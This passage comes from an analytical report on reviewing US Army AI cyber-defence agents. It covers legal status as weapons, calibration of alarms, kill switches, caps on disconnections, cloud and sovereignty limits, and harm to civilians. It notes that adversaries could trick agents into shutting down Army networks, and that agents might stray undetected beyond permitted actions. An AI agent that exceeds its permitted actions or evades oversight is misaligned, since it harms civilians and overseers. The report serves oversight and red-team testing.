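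Some runs should include civilian devices that match the triggers in all but one detail. Others should cut contact halfway through, or move an infected laptop to a simulated home network. Afterwards the engineers should examine every device for surviving code, including devices that were switched off when the agent erased itself.

### Reviewing the defensive agents

Griffin is probably not a weapon. Blocking an address at the Army's own firewall or fixing a flaw on its own server does no violence to an adversary, and the Army's regulation covers only weapons and weapon systems. In an October statement, Pugh promised to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors", which would give a reviewer more to consider. Biller and Schmitt would treat the use of decoys as a method of warfare, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found no specific American requirement to review new methods.

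A legal check would still be worth doing. In wartime, the duty of constant care could apply to a defensive action that cuts off a hospital. Commanders would also want to know whether the agent might disable their own communications.

Aiming the agent is much easier here because the Army can list its machines and label the critical ones. It can test the agent on an accurate copy of part of the network and correct the list when something changes. Griffin's seven functions also give the agent far fewer ways to go wrong than a command line would. Lexington's agents may have more freedom. Some play the part of attackers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, and the public descriptions include no similar list of permitted actions.

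The agent can still mistake an administrator working late for an intruder. Griffin's confidence settings help only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 95 in 100 of the alarms it raises with 95 per cent confidence should be real, and engineers can check this against records of past intrusions. The match also has to hold on busy days, since an unusual military exercise may look like an attack.

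Defensive actions are easier to reverse, but an undo function cannot always reverse their effects. If the agent disconnects the pharmacy server at a military hospital, an administrator can restore the connection in 20 minutes, but some patients may have missed medicine by then. The kill switch stops only pending actions. The Army should also be able to stop lower-level responses, since a thousand temporary blocks can do as much damage as one serious shutdown.

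An enemy could trick the agent into shutting down the Army's own network by making healthy machines look infected. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's programme for defensive cyber warfare, warned that if adversaries attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed". The Army could cap the number of machines an agent may disconnect in an hour and allow only a person to raise the cap. A team playing the enemy should then try to make the agent exceed it.

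Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed is encouraging, but he did not say how many missions the agents had run or how the command would detect straying, which matters because Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents. The task force also avoids commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. This may make it easier to keep a tested version unchanged, but public test results for those models are of little use in assessing Lexington's agents.

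His plan to loosen the guardrails affects when a new review is due. The guardrails are part of the agent's configuration, so each time the command plans to loosen one, it should first repeat the tests with the looser limit and record who approved it. The same applies when the task force shares its tools with the Defence Department's cyber defence command, whose networks may contain systems that the Army never tested.

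### Where the Army's own network ends

The Army needs no foreign government's permission to remove a program from its own network. If an agent changes a computer in another country without that government's permission, the change may violate the country's sovereignty, at least in the view of most governments that have published a position. In armed conflict, the targeting rules also apply if the change amounts to an attack.

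The boundary is less clear when the Army rents computers from a cloud company. An agent can safely shut down a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, if only the Army uses it. But the physical computer it runs on may also host other customers' virtual machines, and shutting that down could disrupt them. Many websites can also share one address. If the agent blocked an intruder's address at the Army's firewall, soldiers might lose access to a medical supplier that used the same address.

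An agent that acts only on the Army's own network can also harm civilians. For example, it could cut off a town's water company that relies on an Army base for its internet connection. The Army should record such dependencies and require human approval before an agent disconnects anything a hospital or utility relies on. Where waiting for approval would let an intruder cause greater harm, a human could approve a specific emergency action in advance.

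An agent that stays inside the Army's network can still cause effects outside it through deception. Sending an intruder to a decoy inside the network affects only the intruder's work. But if the decoy contains a file that erases the intruder's computer when opened, the damage occurs outside the network. A reviewer should therefore ask where the effects occur, because a rule that only confined the agent to the network would miss this case.

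Most of the questions about ECHOTRIBBLE arise when it follows an intruder to the intruder's server. The Army no longer knows what else runs there, and the agent's undo function works through the Army's own security products, so it cannot repair someone else's machine. In peacetime, the Army can justify the response as a countermeasure only if the target is a state that violated international law first. Tracing an address to a country does not show that the country's government was responsible.

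Disabling hijacked machines raises harder problems. An enemy might route an attack through a dentist's computer in a third country. In an armed conflict, a civilian object can become a military objective through its use, but only while disabling it offers a definite military advantage. That advantage may disappear within minutes if the intruder moves to another machine, and the dentist may lose patient records unrelated to the attack. Blocking the traffic at the Army's own firewall would often give similar protection, and the duty to take precautions would then favour blocking it over disabling the computer.

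In his October statement, Pugh called for agents to scale "network defense and disruption", wording that matches the American cyber strategy of March 2026. He did not explain whose systems the agents would disrupt. The published examples of Griffin's functions all seem to act on the Army's own systems. If the Army later gives the agents a tool that can change other people's computers, its lawyers should withdraw any finding that Griffin is not a weapon and review Griffin again, asking the questions they would ask about ECHOTRIBBLE.
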